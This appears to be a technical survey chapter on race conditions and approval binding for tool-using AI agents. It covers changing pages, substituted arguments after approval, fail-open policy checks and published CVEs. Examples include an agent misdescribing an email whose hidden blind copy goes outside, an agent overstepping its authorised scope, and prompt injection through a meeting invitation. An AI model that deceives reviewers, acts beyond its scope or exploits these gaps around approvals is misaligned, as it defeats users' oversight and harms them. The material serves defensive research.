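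The old value also stays in the agent's context. *CoAgent* (2026), which proposes a way for several agents to share resources, uses the term "stale-view gap" for when an agent keeps using a value it read earlier at every later step, even after someone has changed it. The interval in which a change can go unnoticed therefore starts when the agent reads the value, which in a long session could be an hour before it acts.

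### *Mind the Gap*

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study this fault in agents that use tools. They took the 97 tasks in AgentDojo and removed the prompt-injection tasks and any that needed only one tool call, which left 66 tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. They labelled 56 of these vulnerable, meaning that a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since.

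This is a count of opportunities, not of successful attacks. A task where the agent checks a calendar and then books a free hour could count as vulnerable even if nobody else is likely to edit the calendar.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
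- **Monitoring pairs of tools.** GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and labelled every pair that could form a check and a use. The monitor was designed to halt an agent about to complete such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the plans that the agent produced.
- **Fusing two tools into one**, so that the model doesn't run between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average interval from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

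The monitor did only slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.62 on the reference solutions and 0.57 on the agent's own plans, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lilienthal and Hong blame the limited information in the tool descriptions. The same two tools can form a check and a use in one task and be unrelated in another, so the monitor would also need the user's request.

Fusing tools worked much better. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tools as atomic, meaning nothing can happen between the two steps, but a 0.07-second interval still leaves time for another program to act. A fused tool also has to make the decision in code. It could check that a channel exists before posting a message, but it couldn't decide whether a message sounds urgent enough to need a reply.

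With all three defences, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which is too small to show much. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans. Perhaps it includes only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, we can infer little from the drop about the many cases the monitor missed.

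### Web pages and screens that change

Later studies examined the interval within a single step, between the moment an agent looks at a page and the moment it clicks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, with three kinds of change:

- **Layout:** a subscription pop-up appears where the agent was about to click.
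- **Data:** a ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit has decided to buy.
- **Expiry:** a one-time password expires before the agent submits it.

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three avoided the layout failures because they select an element in the page's structure instead of a position on the screen. All ten failed every data and expiry case. For the ticket, selecting the right button doesn't help because only the price has changed.

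The purpose-built pages were timed to change while the agent was planning, so the results show what happens when a page changes at that moment, not how often such changes occur. Some of the failures were also mild, such as reporting a share price that had changed by the time the agent answered.

Desktop agents have the same problem across a whole screen. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The paper cites a similar range for Android agents, 4.18 to 15.43 seconds.

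In one of Xu's tests, a program already running in the user's session raised its own window over the target during the interval. The click landed on that window in all 45 trials, while the agent reported that it had clicked the original button. An attacker who can run programs as the user could often do the damage without the agent. The more common danger is probably an ordinary dialog that opens during that interval.

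### How likely a change is, with and without an attacker

Suppose changes to whatever the agent checked arrive at random, once a minute on average, and have nothing to do with the agent. The expected number of changes in *t* seconds is *t*/60, and the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−*t*/60)

| Interval | Length | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Between two fused tool calls | 0.07 seconds | 0.12% |
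| Between two separate tool calls | 1.70 seconds | 2.8% |
| Between a desktop screenshot and the click | 6.51 seconds | 10.3% |
| While waiting for approval | 5 minutes | 99.3% |

For short intervals, the chance of a change is roughly proportional to the interval's length, so fusing two tools makes a change about 24 times less likely. But if the agent reads the value before a five-minute approval, a change is almost certain, and saving a second or two elsewhere hardly matters. The rate of change is just as important, since something that changes once a day has only a 0.35% chance of changing during the same five minutes.

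These figures describe accidental changes, so they do not limit an attacker, who can choose when to make the change. An attacker who controls a web page or tool server that the agent reads will receive the read request, and so can tell when the interval begins. An attacker can also keep trying: at 0.12% per attempt, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is about 70%.

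Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested several methods on a PostgreSQL database, including one that read a record, checked it and then wrote to it in a separate step. With that method, at most 0.2% of attempts had an unsafe result when changes arrived at random. When the researchers placed the change between the check and the write, 45.5% did, the same as with no check. Those were all the trials with a harmful change; the rest had a harmless change or none.

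Dean and Hu had hoped to make such attacks impractical by repeating the check and the opening of the file. With *k* extra rounds, the attacker has to win 2*k* + 1 races. If the attacker has an independent chance *p* of winning each race, the chance of winning them all is about *p*^(2*k*+1). If *p* is one in a thousand, a single extra round reduces the attacker's chance of success to one in a billion.

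A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues described an attack that beat this defence with very high probability (*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, 2005). They also broke a stronger version that used more randomness and concluded that privileged programs should never use the permission call. If an attacker can time each change well, *p* is close to 1 and the extra rounds add little protection.

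In the browser study, Jiang and colleagues built a defence that leaves about 0.13 seconds between a final check and the click. They simulated an attacker who knew only that planning took between 10 and 15 seconds and had to guess the right moment. If every planning time in that range were equally likely, the best guess would succeed 0.13/5 = 2.6% of the time. In the simulation, one strategy succeeded twice in 1,000 trials and another three times. The defence works well against an attacker who has to guess, but it would do much worse against one who could detect the final check.

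### Remedies, from strongest to weakest

An operator should use the strongest remedy that the service allows. Many websites support only the weakest one.

#### Atomic operations

An atomic operation combines the check and the action so that the state can't change between them. Dean and Hu suggest a new kernel option that would open a file using the ordinary user's permissions, so no separate permission check would be needed. In a database, the update can include the condition, as in "promote this snapshot if its validation has passed and nobody has already promoted it".

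Zheng and colleagues tested this approach against several others. They used 16 kinds of operation and placed each change at the worst possible moment.

| Method | Unsafe results | Harmless changes that caused a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% |
| Read and check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check authorisation in a separate service, then write | 9.1% | 0% |
| Write only if the version number is the same | 0% | 80% |
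| Write only if the safety conditions hold | 0% | 0% |
| Lock the record, check it, then write | 0% | 0% |

The separate authorisation check failed when someone revoked permission after the service answered but before the write. The write tested every other condition, so only the authorisation could go out of date.

A condition in the update covers only what its author thought to include. The researchers added five hazards that their conditions did not mention, and the conditions caught none of them in any trial. In one, another job started to depend on a file that the agent was about to delete, and the database recorded that dependency in a different table. Even with this table added, the condition failed in all 100 trials where the two operations overlapped. No unsafe deletion occurred once both operations had to lock the same record first.

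Locks also work when the decision takes several steps, but an agent that holds a lock during a five-minute approval could stop everyone else's work on that record. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locking before the read when a wasted model call would be a bigger loss than a missed chance to work on the same item. An agent that can't get the lock then drops the operation before spending more on the model.

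#### Conditional writes on a version number

Many services give each record a version number or tag that changes with every edit. The agent's write includes the version it read, and the service rejects the write if the record has changed since then. Web services can do this with the `If-Match` header, and Kubernetes, which manages containers, has a similar field.

A version check requires no list of safety conditions, but it treats a new note in an audit log the same as a failed validation, so it refused 80% of the harmless changes in the PostgreSQL test. It also caught three of the five hazards that the written conditions missed, because those three altered the record itself. It is therefore a sensible default when nobody can list every condition.

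The harness should store the version number itself. In tests, 4.9% of results were unsafe when the check used the number that the model wrote in its request, compared with none when it used the number stored by the harness. If a model reads version 17 but puts 18 in its request, and a harmful change then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the write goes through. One small model gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its requests. The models that copied the number reliably had few or no unsafe results.

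After a refusal, the agent needs current information. In a test where no retry was safe, the models retried after 48.2% of refusals when they were told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried after only 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system for coding agents that share files. When STORM rejects an agent's edit, it sends the agent the file's new contents and a list of the differences. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits.

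#### Handles instead of names

If the service has no conditional write, the agent can at least refer to a fixed object. It can use a file descriptor for a file, and a message's identifier instead of "the latest email", which may mean a different message a minute later.

For the release, a branch name is like a path because it can point to a different commit after each merge, but a commit's identifier always refers to the same contents. If the agent tests one commit and `release.sh` builds a clean copy of it, the colleague's merge can't get into the package.

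Most handles fix which object the agent uses but not the object's contents. Another program can still edit an open file, just as the ticket's price could change even if the agent clicks the right button.

#### Snapshots

A snapshot also fixes the contents, because the agent checks and uses one frozen copy. It suits work with many files, such as testing and building a package. But the copy can become outdated before the agent acts on the outside world. For example, the colleague's merge might have been an urgent security fix that the user would have wanted in version 2.4.1. So when the work is ready, the operator still needs to compare the snapshot with the current branch, preferably through a conditional write.

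#### A fresh check just before the action

For an ordinary website or desktop program, an agent's only practical option may be to check the state again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues' defence records changes to a page's structure, text and layout while the model is planning, and cancels the click if it finds any. On one of the agents, this reduced the number of failed cases from 14 out of 14 to zero, with each case run ten times, and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A warning in the prompt to watch for page updates made no measurable difference.

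Harmless updates also cancel clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshing advertisements could cause unnecessary pauses, but they did not measure how many. As a stronger remedy, they propose that browsers accept a click together with a condition, such as the target's identity, and carry it out only if the condition still holds, which would make the check and the click atomic.

Xu's version compares a new screenshot and list of open windows with the earlier ones. The comparison took less than 0.1 seconds and stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen. It missed nearly all of the attacks that altered a web page without changing its appearance, which only a check on the page's structure could detect. It raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials. However, on a 1920 × 1080 screen, a change to about 4,100 pixels outside the click area cancels the action, so an ordinary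 message notification could cause a false alarm.

When a person has to approve the action, the fresh check should run after the approval. For the release, the harness could confirm that the branch still points to the tested commit and, if it doesn't, rerun the tests and ask the user to approve again.

### When the action comes before the check

Two faults in Claude Code, both now fixed, made it carry out steps in the wrong order. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. The first fault, the startup flaw, let a project's code run before the user had answered. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail*, an attack worked only if the user started Claude Code in an untrusted directory. GitLab published the advisory, *CVE-2025-59536*, on 3 October 2025.

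The second fault let a repository's settings file change the address that Claude Code contacted (NVD, *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*). Claude Code sent requests to that address before it showed the trust prompt, and those requests could include the user's API keys (GitLab, *CVE-2026-21852*, 2026). Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.65.

Rashidi gives the faults severity scores of 8.8 and 7.5 out of 10, and describes the first as a race in which the action could happen before the check finished. The comparison is useful, but the remedies for an ordinary race would not have helped. The fault could occur without any change to the project's files, and a faster prompt or a second check would still have come too late. Claude Code needed to wait for the user's answer before acting on anything in the project.

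The second fault also shows that fixing one action that runs too early may leave others. An operator can test for them by opening a harmless sample project whose settings try to start a program and contact a test server. Until someone accepts the trust prompt, the program should not start and the server should receive nothing. Blocking outbound connections by default would add a second layer of protection, as long as the block covers the harness itself.

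## Making sure the approved call is the one that runs

The wrong action can run even if the repository stays the same while the user decides. The harness may save the proposed call, reload it after the approval, pass it through hooks and send it to another process, and any of these steps can change the call. Binding ties an approval to one exact action so that the approval can't authorise a different one.

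### How an approved call changes

Claude Code's hooks can rewrite a call as well as allow or deny it, as Wang notes in *Approval Laundering* (2026). Matching hooks run in parallel, so one may approve a call with version 2.4.1 as an argument while another replaces that argument. An operator who needs both a rewrite and a check should rewrite the call and then check it in the same hook, or repeat the check in the tool itself.

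A paused run can also resume with different arguments from the ones that were approved. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on AgentOS, the server for an agent framework called Agno. One user could start and continue runs but couldn't approve anything. An administrator approved that user's simulated transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. The user then continued the run with new arguments, and the server sent 2,000 units to another account. The server checked that no approval was still pending but didn't compare the new arguments with the approved ones. The substitution worked in all five trials on each of seven releases. LangGraph's Agent Server had a similar fault, but only under an access policy that let someone other than the approver edit the paused run.

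A single approval may let an action run twice. If a framework records which approvals have been used in the run's saved state, restoring an earlier copy of that state makes a used approval look unused again.

Finally, the reviewer may see an incomplete description. OpenClaw 2026.2.23 showed the reviewer only part of a shell command and then ran all of it. Version 2026.2.24 compared the full command and rejected the mismatch. Kumar chose these products for their different approval designs, so the results don't show how common the faults are.

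### An audit of ten runtimes

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) is a broader comparison, covering ten runtimes, the frameworks and servers that run agents. The researchers wrote a test for each of nine runtimes and replaced the model with a fixed stand-in, so that only the runtime could affect the result. They reviewed the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its released code. One library had no approval feature, while CrewAI and AutoGen each had two, which the researchers assessed separately.

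The binding test checked whether a call could be changed after its approval, either through the runtime's own function for resuming a run or by editing its stored state. A runtime passed if it resisted both methods and partly passed if it resisted only the first. Changes by the approver didn't count as faults, since an approver may legitimately correct a call.

| Runtime | Binding | What happened | Single use |
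|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | Rejected a resumed run with different arguments | Repeats after a rollback |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Pass | Ran exactly the approved code | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | Kept the arguments on the server | Not applicable |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | Resisted changed confirmations, but not edits to its session store | Repeats after a rollback |
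| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | Ran whatever arguments the saved run contained | Repeats after a rollback |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | Ran whatever arguments the saved run contained | Repeats after a rollback |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | Took the arguments from a message history that the caller supplied | Repeats after a rollback |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, tool hook | Fail (low severity) | Let a later hook change arguments that an earlier one had approved | Pass |

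The researchers could measure binding in eight cases, of which three passed, one partly passed and four failed. The Agno result also extends Kumar's finding, in which the newest affected release was 3.0.9.

Results for the other properties were worse. The researchers tested seven approval features for flooding. None limited how many requests an agent could raise, and in five runtimes a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals. The researchers also read the programming interfaces and found no runtime that produces an approval record an outsider could verify. Most runtimes leave the developer to build the screen that the reviewer reads.

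A pass on binding is therefore a narrow result. MCP passed because its arguments never leave the server, but in another test two different payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000, produced identical approval requests, so a reviewer couldn't have told them apart. The failures also vary in importance. If one person both approves and resumes every run, a weak resume function matters little unless the agent or another program can reach it. The audit didn't run Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, so it has no results for them.

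Pausing can also keep an approved action from running. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, found that CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had saved the approvals, but the actions didn't run because its scheduler no longer listed the approved step as unfinished. After the scheduler was repaired, all 672 ran. In Agno, when a user withdrew one transfer and approved another, the withdrawn transfer still ran in all four test cases with each of three models. Tests of an approval feature should therefore check both that approved actions finish and that withdrawn ones don't start.

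### The binding procedure

Kumar and Kodathala and colleagues recommend similar procedures, which combine as follows:

1. **Resolve the action.** The harness fills in defaults, runs every hook that can rewrite the call, expands any wrapper around the command and finds the files that its paths refer to.
2. **Put it in canonical form.** The same action then always produces the same text, as in Faramesh.
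3. **Show the reviewer that form.** The harness builds the approval screen from the canonical action and keeps the agent's own explanation in a separate, labelled box.
4. **Hash and store the record.** The hash covers the canonical action, the identities of the user and agent, the session, the versions of the policy and of any state the decision relied on, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random value for this approval only. The record goes where the agent can't write.
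5. **Compare at execution.** After the last step that could change the call, the harness resolves it again and computes a new hash. It refuses the call if the hashes differ or if the approval has expired, been used or been withdrawn.
6. **Use up the approval and run the stored action.** One atomic operation marks the approval as used, so two workers can't both claim it.

In symbols, if *a* is the canonical action and *c* contains the identities, versions, expiry and nonce, the harness stores

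*h* = H(*a*, *c*)

and later runs an action *a′* in context *c′* only if H(*a′*, *c′*) = *h* and nobody has used *h* before. The context *c′* combines the current identities and versions with the stored expiry and nonce. A call's identifier or a note that the run is "approved" can't replace this comparison, because both can stay the same while the arguments change.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, ASU, that follows this design. In scripted attacks, it stopped every substitution and replay, whereas all of them succeeded when the approval named only the run. ASU took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval, excluding network delays and the reviewer's time.

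The comparison belongs in the code that runs the action, because a check in the user interface covers only that interface. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from a content-management project, describes this mistake. One approval screen checked a hash of what the reviewer had seen, but a second screen never received the hash. The code could also run a destructive call after failing to record who had approved it.

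Conversion to canonical form needs testing too. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a gate had to recognise protected data inside proposed actions. Converting the data to canonical form before matching reduced forbidden actions in 22 of 40 comparisons but increased them in eight. The conversion had replaced a plain text match that would have caught some of these actions, so an operator should keep the older match as a second check.

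### What the reviewer reads

Binding can't help if the reviewer approves the wrong action. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and describes the email accurately except for the copy. Fifteen language models acting as reviewers all approved the email based on that description. When they were shown a screen built from the actual call, which listed both recipients, all 15 refused to approve it.

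Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the actual call. When they saw the actual call, they also refused 16% of harmless calls, mostly because the test emails contained obvious placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, the figure would be about 2%.

These results apply to automated reviewers, since the study included no people. A simulated reviewer who believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared let 54% of attacks through, even when the accurate screen was shown beside it. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. Where people approve actions, hiding the explanation until they ask for it seems a sensible default.

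A series of accurate approval screens can still lead to a bad result. A user might approve copying a configuration file into the package folder and, an hour later, approve publishing the package, without realising that the file contains a password. Both calls run exactly as approved, but together they publish the password. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a record that traces data through earlier steps, so that the second screen can show the combined effect of both calls.

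### The approval for `release.sh`

If the record contains only `./release.sh 2.4.1`, its hash stays the same when someone adds a line to the script. For the release, a useful record would include at least the following:

| Part of the record | Value | Change it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `./release.sh` and `2.4.1` as separate arguments | A different script or version number |
| Script contents | A hash of the file's bytes | An edit to the script |
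| Source code | The identifier of the tested commit | A colleague's merge |
| Environment | The working directory, Git hooks and the folders searched for programs | A different program with the same name |
| Identity | The user, the agent and the session | Use by a sub-agent or in a later session |
| Policy | The version of the release rules | A release freeze that began after the approval |
| Validity | An expiry 15 minutes away and a nonce | Late or repeated use |

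A person can't tell from a hash what a script does, so the approval screen should also show the script's text, or the lines that differ from the last version the user approved.

The hash also doesn't control which bytes the shell reads, because the file can change before the shell opens it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *From Approval to Execution* that, for this reason, two repairs can inspect the same fields and have opposite results. One workflow tool checked a file and then read it again before running it, so a change made after the check took effect. When the tool instead ran the copy it had checked, the same change had no effect.

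The paper's rule is that a program must either run the unchangeable copy it checked, or check and use the final version in one uninterrupted operation. Five repairs that followed this rule prevented all 60 unapproved effects in tests on released software. The rule applies to every input that can affect the result, so saving a copy of `release.sh` isn't enough if the script then reads the package's name and destination from a file the agent can edit.

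#### Unchanged commands with extra effects

Wang tested this problem with Claude Code. The user had approved the command `git commit -m "wip"`, and the repository had a Git hook that added every changed file to each commit. In nine of 20 runs, the commit included a private scratch file that the user hadn't meant to include. In eight of those nine, the agent had run the command exactly as approved.

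Wang then tested a token that tied each approval to the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. It would have stopped only one of the nine commits, in which the agent had appended a second command. In another test, a planted program with the same name as an ordinary command ran in all 20 trials. But a sub-agent had used the main agent's approval in 18 of 19 runs, and including the agent's identity in the token prevented all 18.

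These rates show that the tool's name and arguments can stay the same while the effect changes, but they don't estimate how often this happens in real projects, because Wang planted the Git hook and the false program. For the release, the harness could make a fresh clone of the tested commit, which leaves out the local Git hooks, and run the saved script there with a fixed list of program folders. It could also compare the result with an approved one, as EffectMatch does.

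### Pinned plugins with unchecked contents

A release script may also download packages or plugins, which projects often pin to one version. A pin is useful only if the software checks that what it received matches the pin. Even if the pin is a commit's identifier, the program that fetches the commit may return different code.

In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a fault of this kind in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed commit, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell*. The agents requested the pinned commit but didn't confirm they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would report that it had installed the reviewed version.

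The remedy is to check the code on disk after the download and stop if it doesn't match the pin. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* notes that marketplaces can't fix the fault, so users have to update their agents. Constantin reports fixes in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code and version 0.146.0 of Codex. By 21 September, Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot, and Google didn't plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

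An approval record for `release.sh` needs the same check. If the harness copies a commit identifier into the record but never verifies the files in its clone, the record can contain the right commit while the script builds from different files.

### Crashes and retries

Suppose the approved upload reaches the registry, but the connection fails before the reply arrives. If the harness sends the request again, it may publish twice. If it reports a failure instead, the user may approve an unnecessary second release.

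Majid (2026), in *HGC*, proposes rules for this situation. HGC stands for Host Governance Contract, and the host is the system that enforces an organisation's policy and keeps its records. The host treats three events separately:

1. **Decide.** The host, or a person whose approval it requires, decides whether one exact version of the action may proceed. Any material change creates a new version and needs a new decision.
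2. **Admit.** The host saves a record that permits one attempt. This record includes a single-use dispatch right, which is permission to send the request to the outside system at most once.
3. **Send.** Just before sending, the host checks the approval and policy again. It then marks the right as used, saves that fact and sends the request.

The host marks the right as used before it sends the request. If it crashes before marking the right, it hasn't sent anything and can continue normally after a restart. If it crashes afterwards, it can't determine whether the request was sent, so it records the outcome as unknown and doesn't send again. It also holds back other actions that might repeat the first one, even if the agent proposes them under a new identifier. By default, it holds back every action HGC covers in the run.

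For the release, the host would then check whether the registry has version 2.4.1. If it does, the host records a success. The version may be missing at first because the registry is still processing the archive, so its absence doesn't prove that the upload failed. If the registry has clearly rejected the upload, the user can approve a new attempt.

Sometimes the host will stop for a request that it never sent. That delay is acceptable for a payment, where a repeat could be expensive, but the precaution matters less for a registry that refuses a second upload of the same version. HGC also works better for a separate `publish` call than for the whole script, since a crash halfway through `release.sh` would leave the status of the commit, the upload and the nightly job uncertain.

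The record of used rights must survive both a crash and a rollback, a requirement that five of the audited runtimes did not meet. The operator should therefore store it outside the run's saved state. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar single-use permission and records its use in a ledger before the action runs. The operator must also turn off automatic retries in any connection library, because they could send a request twice under one approval. Even then, the outside system might process a single request twice. Majid presents HGC as a design, with no implementation or measurements so far.

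### The cost of exact approvals

Strict binding rejects harmless changes along with dangerous ones. If the record covers every byte, fixing a typo in a comment in `release.sh` invalidates the approval. In 10 of Wang's 20 commit tests, the agent tried a narrower command, usually naming the one file it wanted to commit. Claude Code refused the narrower command because it didn't match the approved text, but accepted the original command, which had an unwanted effect.

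Each refusal can lead to another prompt, and people who see many prompts may stop reading them. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a user who became more likely to approve with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system prompted the user about everything, 62% when it prompted about nothing, and 31% when it prompted only about amounts and new payees. The ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation doesn't establish how often to prompt, but it suggests that extra prompts can offset some of the benefit of exact binding.

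One way to reduce prompts is to leave out of the record details that can't affect the result, such as the name of a temporary log file. Someone has to choose these details separately for each tool, because the working directory may not matter to a tool that sends a message, but it determines which `release.sh` runs.

Another option is a limited grant, which lets one approval cover several similar calls. ASU's grants fix every argument except amounts, which are capped, and free text, which has a length limit. They never allow a new recipient, account, path or web address, and they expire after a set time or number of uses. In the simulation, grants cut the success rate of attempts to reach a new recipient from 20% to zero when the reviewer read the screen but sometimes missed a detail. When the reviewer often approved without reading, the success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless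 approval also covered later calls.

If the agent releases through a `publish` tool, a grant could let it revise the release notes without asking again, as long as the package, version and archive stay the same. A change to `release.sh` should always need a new approval, because one added line can do anything the script's permissions allow. The harness can shorten that review by showing only the changed lines.

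## Choosing a combination of checks and what happens when one fails

An approval protects a release only if some component checks the call against the approval before the call runs. That component may be slow, overloaded or switched off. So for each rule, the operator has to decide where to enforce it and what should happen when the check can't return a result.

### Placing one rule at a time

It is easier to start from a rule and the effect it protects than from a product. Four questions settle most of the choice:

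1. **Does the rule depend on what the user asked for?** "Publish only what the user requested" needs the conversation, which the harness has. "Never read the signing key" doesn't.
2. **Would one missed route be enough to cause the harm?** If so, the check belongs where the routes meet: in the sandbox, the kernel, the network or, best of all, the service that makes the change.
3. **What does the operator control?** Control of the agent's code allows a check inside the harness, control of the host allows a sandbox or kernel check, and control of the network allows a gateway and an egress filter.
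4. **Can anyone undo the effect?** If not, the check has to finish before the action starts, and it should refuse the action when it can't decide.

A rule that depends on the user's intent and must cover every call usually needs two checks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email salary information to an outside address. A wrapper around the email tool can block outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this email from one the user requested. A check in the harness can trace the email back to the invitation, but a sub-agent could bypass that check by calling the email service directly, and only the service can reliably refuse that call.

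Surapani and colleagues also sort actions by their consequences. Low-risk reads proceed with logging, while external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments need fresh approval from the owner. Publishing a package would belong in the second group.

The placement must also provide the information the rule needs. Shaw tested Oathpost, his own system for checking agent actions, with one policy at four placements. When a call reached the policy service without a destination, the service marked the list of permitted hosts as "not applicable" and allowed the call. An operator who wrote that list but deployed only a gateway with no destination settings would have had no control over destinations. Before relying on a rule, the operator should test that it can refuse a call at the placement where it will run.

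### The AARM comparison

In the AARM specification of February 2026, Errico compares four placements:

| | Gateway | Inside the agent's process | Kernel | Vendor's hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator controls | The network | The agent's code | The host | Only the policy |
| Context available | Limited | Full | None | Depends on the vendor |
| Resistance to bypass | High | Medium | Very high | Depends on the vendor |
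| If the check is unavailable | Refuses | Configurable, with refusal recommended | Not specified | Configurable, and refusal must be an option |

The ratings are based on a design argument, since Errico didn't measure any of the placements. The "high" rating for gateways assumes that the network forces tool traffic through them. It applies only to calls that use the tool protocol, so it doesn't cover the upload inside `release.sh`.

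The kernel column seems to overstate coverage. Errico writes that every system call from the agent passes through the monitor, so avoiding it takes a kernel exploit or a process outside the monitored environment. But ActPlane missed a UDP message and data sent over an already open connection because it had no hooks for either, and neither case involved a kernel exploit.

The same column is too pessimistic about context. Errico doubts that a kernel monitor alone can connect reading a sensitive file with sending data later, but ActPlane's labels and ContractWarden's restrictions are designed to do this. Such a monitor still can't determine whether the user wanted the upload, so AARM's requirement to pair it with a check that has more context is sound.

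The last row conflicts with another part of the specification, which forbids any fail-open mode that bypasses the policy, so an in-process check set to fail open would presumably not comply. A buyer should ask which setting a product ships with.

Errico also expects an in-process check to add less delay than a gateway. Shaw found the same on one laptop, where the median decision took 39.5 milliseconds in the agent's process, 43.9 through a coding agent's hook, 54.7 at an egress proxy and 91.8 at a gateway. Even the gateway would add only about 18 seconds to a session of 200 calls, so delay is a poor reason to choose a weaker placement for a coding agent.

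### Untested combinations

Errico recommends combining a check that has context with a kernel backstop. The reasoning is good, but there is little evidence on how much the second layer adds. Rashidi's July 2026 survey of 39 papers includes five on isolation and six on access control, but none of these 11 compares the two kinds of mechanism on a shared benchmark. They therefore don't show whether a sandbox or a permission system stops more of the same attacks. Zheng and colleagues' test of ActPlane comes fairly close, because it ran kernel rules and tool-call checks on the same traces, but it compared ways of enforcing rules and did not include a sandbox.

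Rashidi infers this gap from missing comparisons, and the search was not exhaustive. The survey identifies four others:

- Developers of isolation and access-control systems have not retested them against the bypasses that ShellSieve found in real denylists.
- Researchers study TOCTOU faults and poisoned MCP tool descriptions separately, although in both cases the agent relies on an earlier check that may no longer hold.
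- The enforcement papers assume that whoever wrote the policy made no mistakes.
- None of the access-control papers addresses an agent that takes extra actions within its permissions. In one benchmark, removing the statement of authorised scope from the prompt raised the rate of such actions in Claude Code from 0% to 17.1%.

If the publishing token for a release covers five packages, an agent asked to publish one of them may decide that a second also needs an update, and a rule that allows publishing would let it publish both. A token that covers only the requested package prevents this without requiring a judgement about the agent's intent.

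### Failing closed and failing open

A check fails closed if it blocks actions when it can't reach a decision, and fails open if it lets them through. An asynchronous check lets the action start and returns its decision later.

| Behaviour | Cost in security | Cost in interrupted work |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Low, unless people switch the check off because it blocks too often | Every outage or overload stops the actions it covers |
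| Fail open with an alert | Actions during the outage run unchecked | None at first, though someone has to review the alerts |
| Asynchronous | The action may finish before the verdict, so the check can stop only later steps | None |

An agent can sometimes cause a check to fail, so failing open is riskier than it would be if outages were rare accidents. Oathpost's hook measured the size of each call before sending it to the policy service. The size check couldn't process very large integers and treated calls containing them as oversized, so those calls never reached the service. The hook refused them in sessions set to fail closed, but in sessions set to fail open it gave no verdict and left the decision to the coding agent's own permission process.

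Even roles meant to enforce a policy failed open by default. Since the model writes the arguments, a prompt injection could have triggered the fault. Shaw recommends setting every enforcing role to fail closed and reviewing any check that runs before the policy service. He demonstrated the fault on the hook alone, without a real coding agent, so the result doesn't show how often such a call would have run.

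Overload can have the same effect as an outage. Each worker process in Oathpost's policy service accepts 64 requests at a time and answers any others as if it were unavailable (Shaw, 2026, *No Decision Without a Record*). One busy agent could therefore push another agent's calls onto the fail-open path. Separate request limits for each agent would reduce this risk.

A service can also fail partially. If Oathpost loses the store that holds its call counters, it refuses calls only for enforcing roles set to fail closed. For other roles it treats the counters as zero, so a limit of three calls a minute stops applying while the service appears to work normally. The record marks the rule as not evaluated, but someone has to read the record to notice.

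#### Several checks at once

Suppose a call must pass three checks, each unavailable 0.1% of the time and independent of the others. If all three fail closed, the share of calls refused because of an outage is

1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.3%

If all three fail open and any of them could enforce the rule, the chance that all are missing at once is 0.001³, or one in a billion. That figure assumes the checks fail independently, but Oathpost's four placements all use the same policy service. If that service is down 0.1% of the time, all the checks that rely on it are missing 0.1% of the time. Neither figure applies if an attacker can cause the outage.

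#### When stopping does harm

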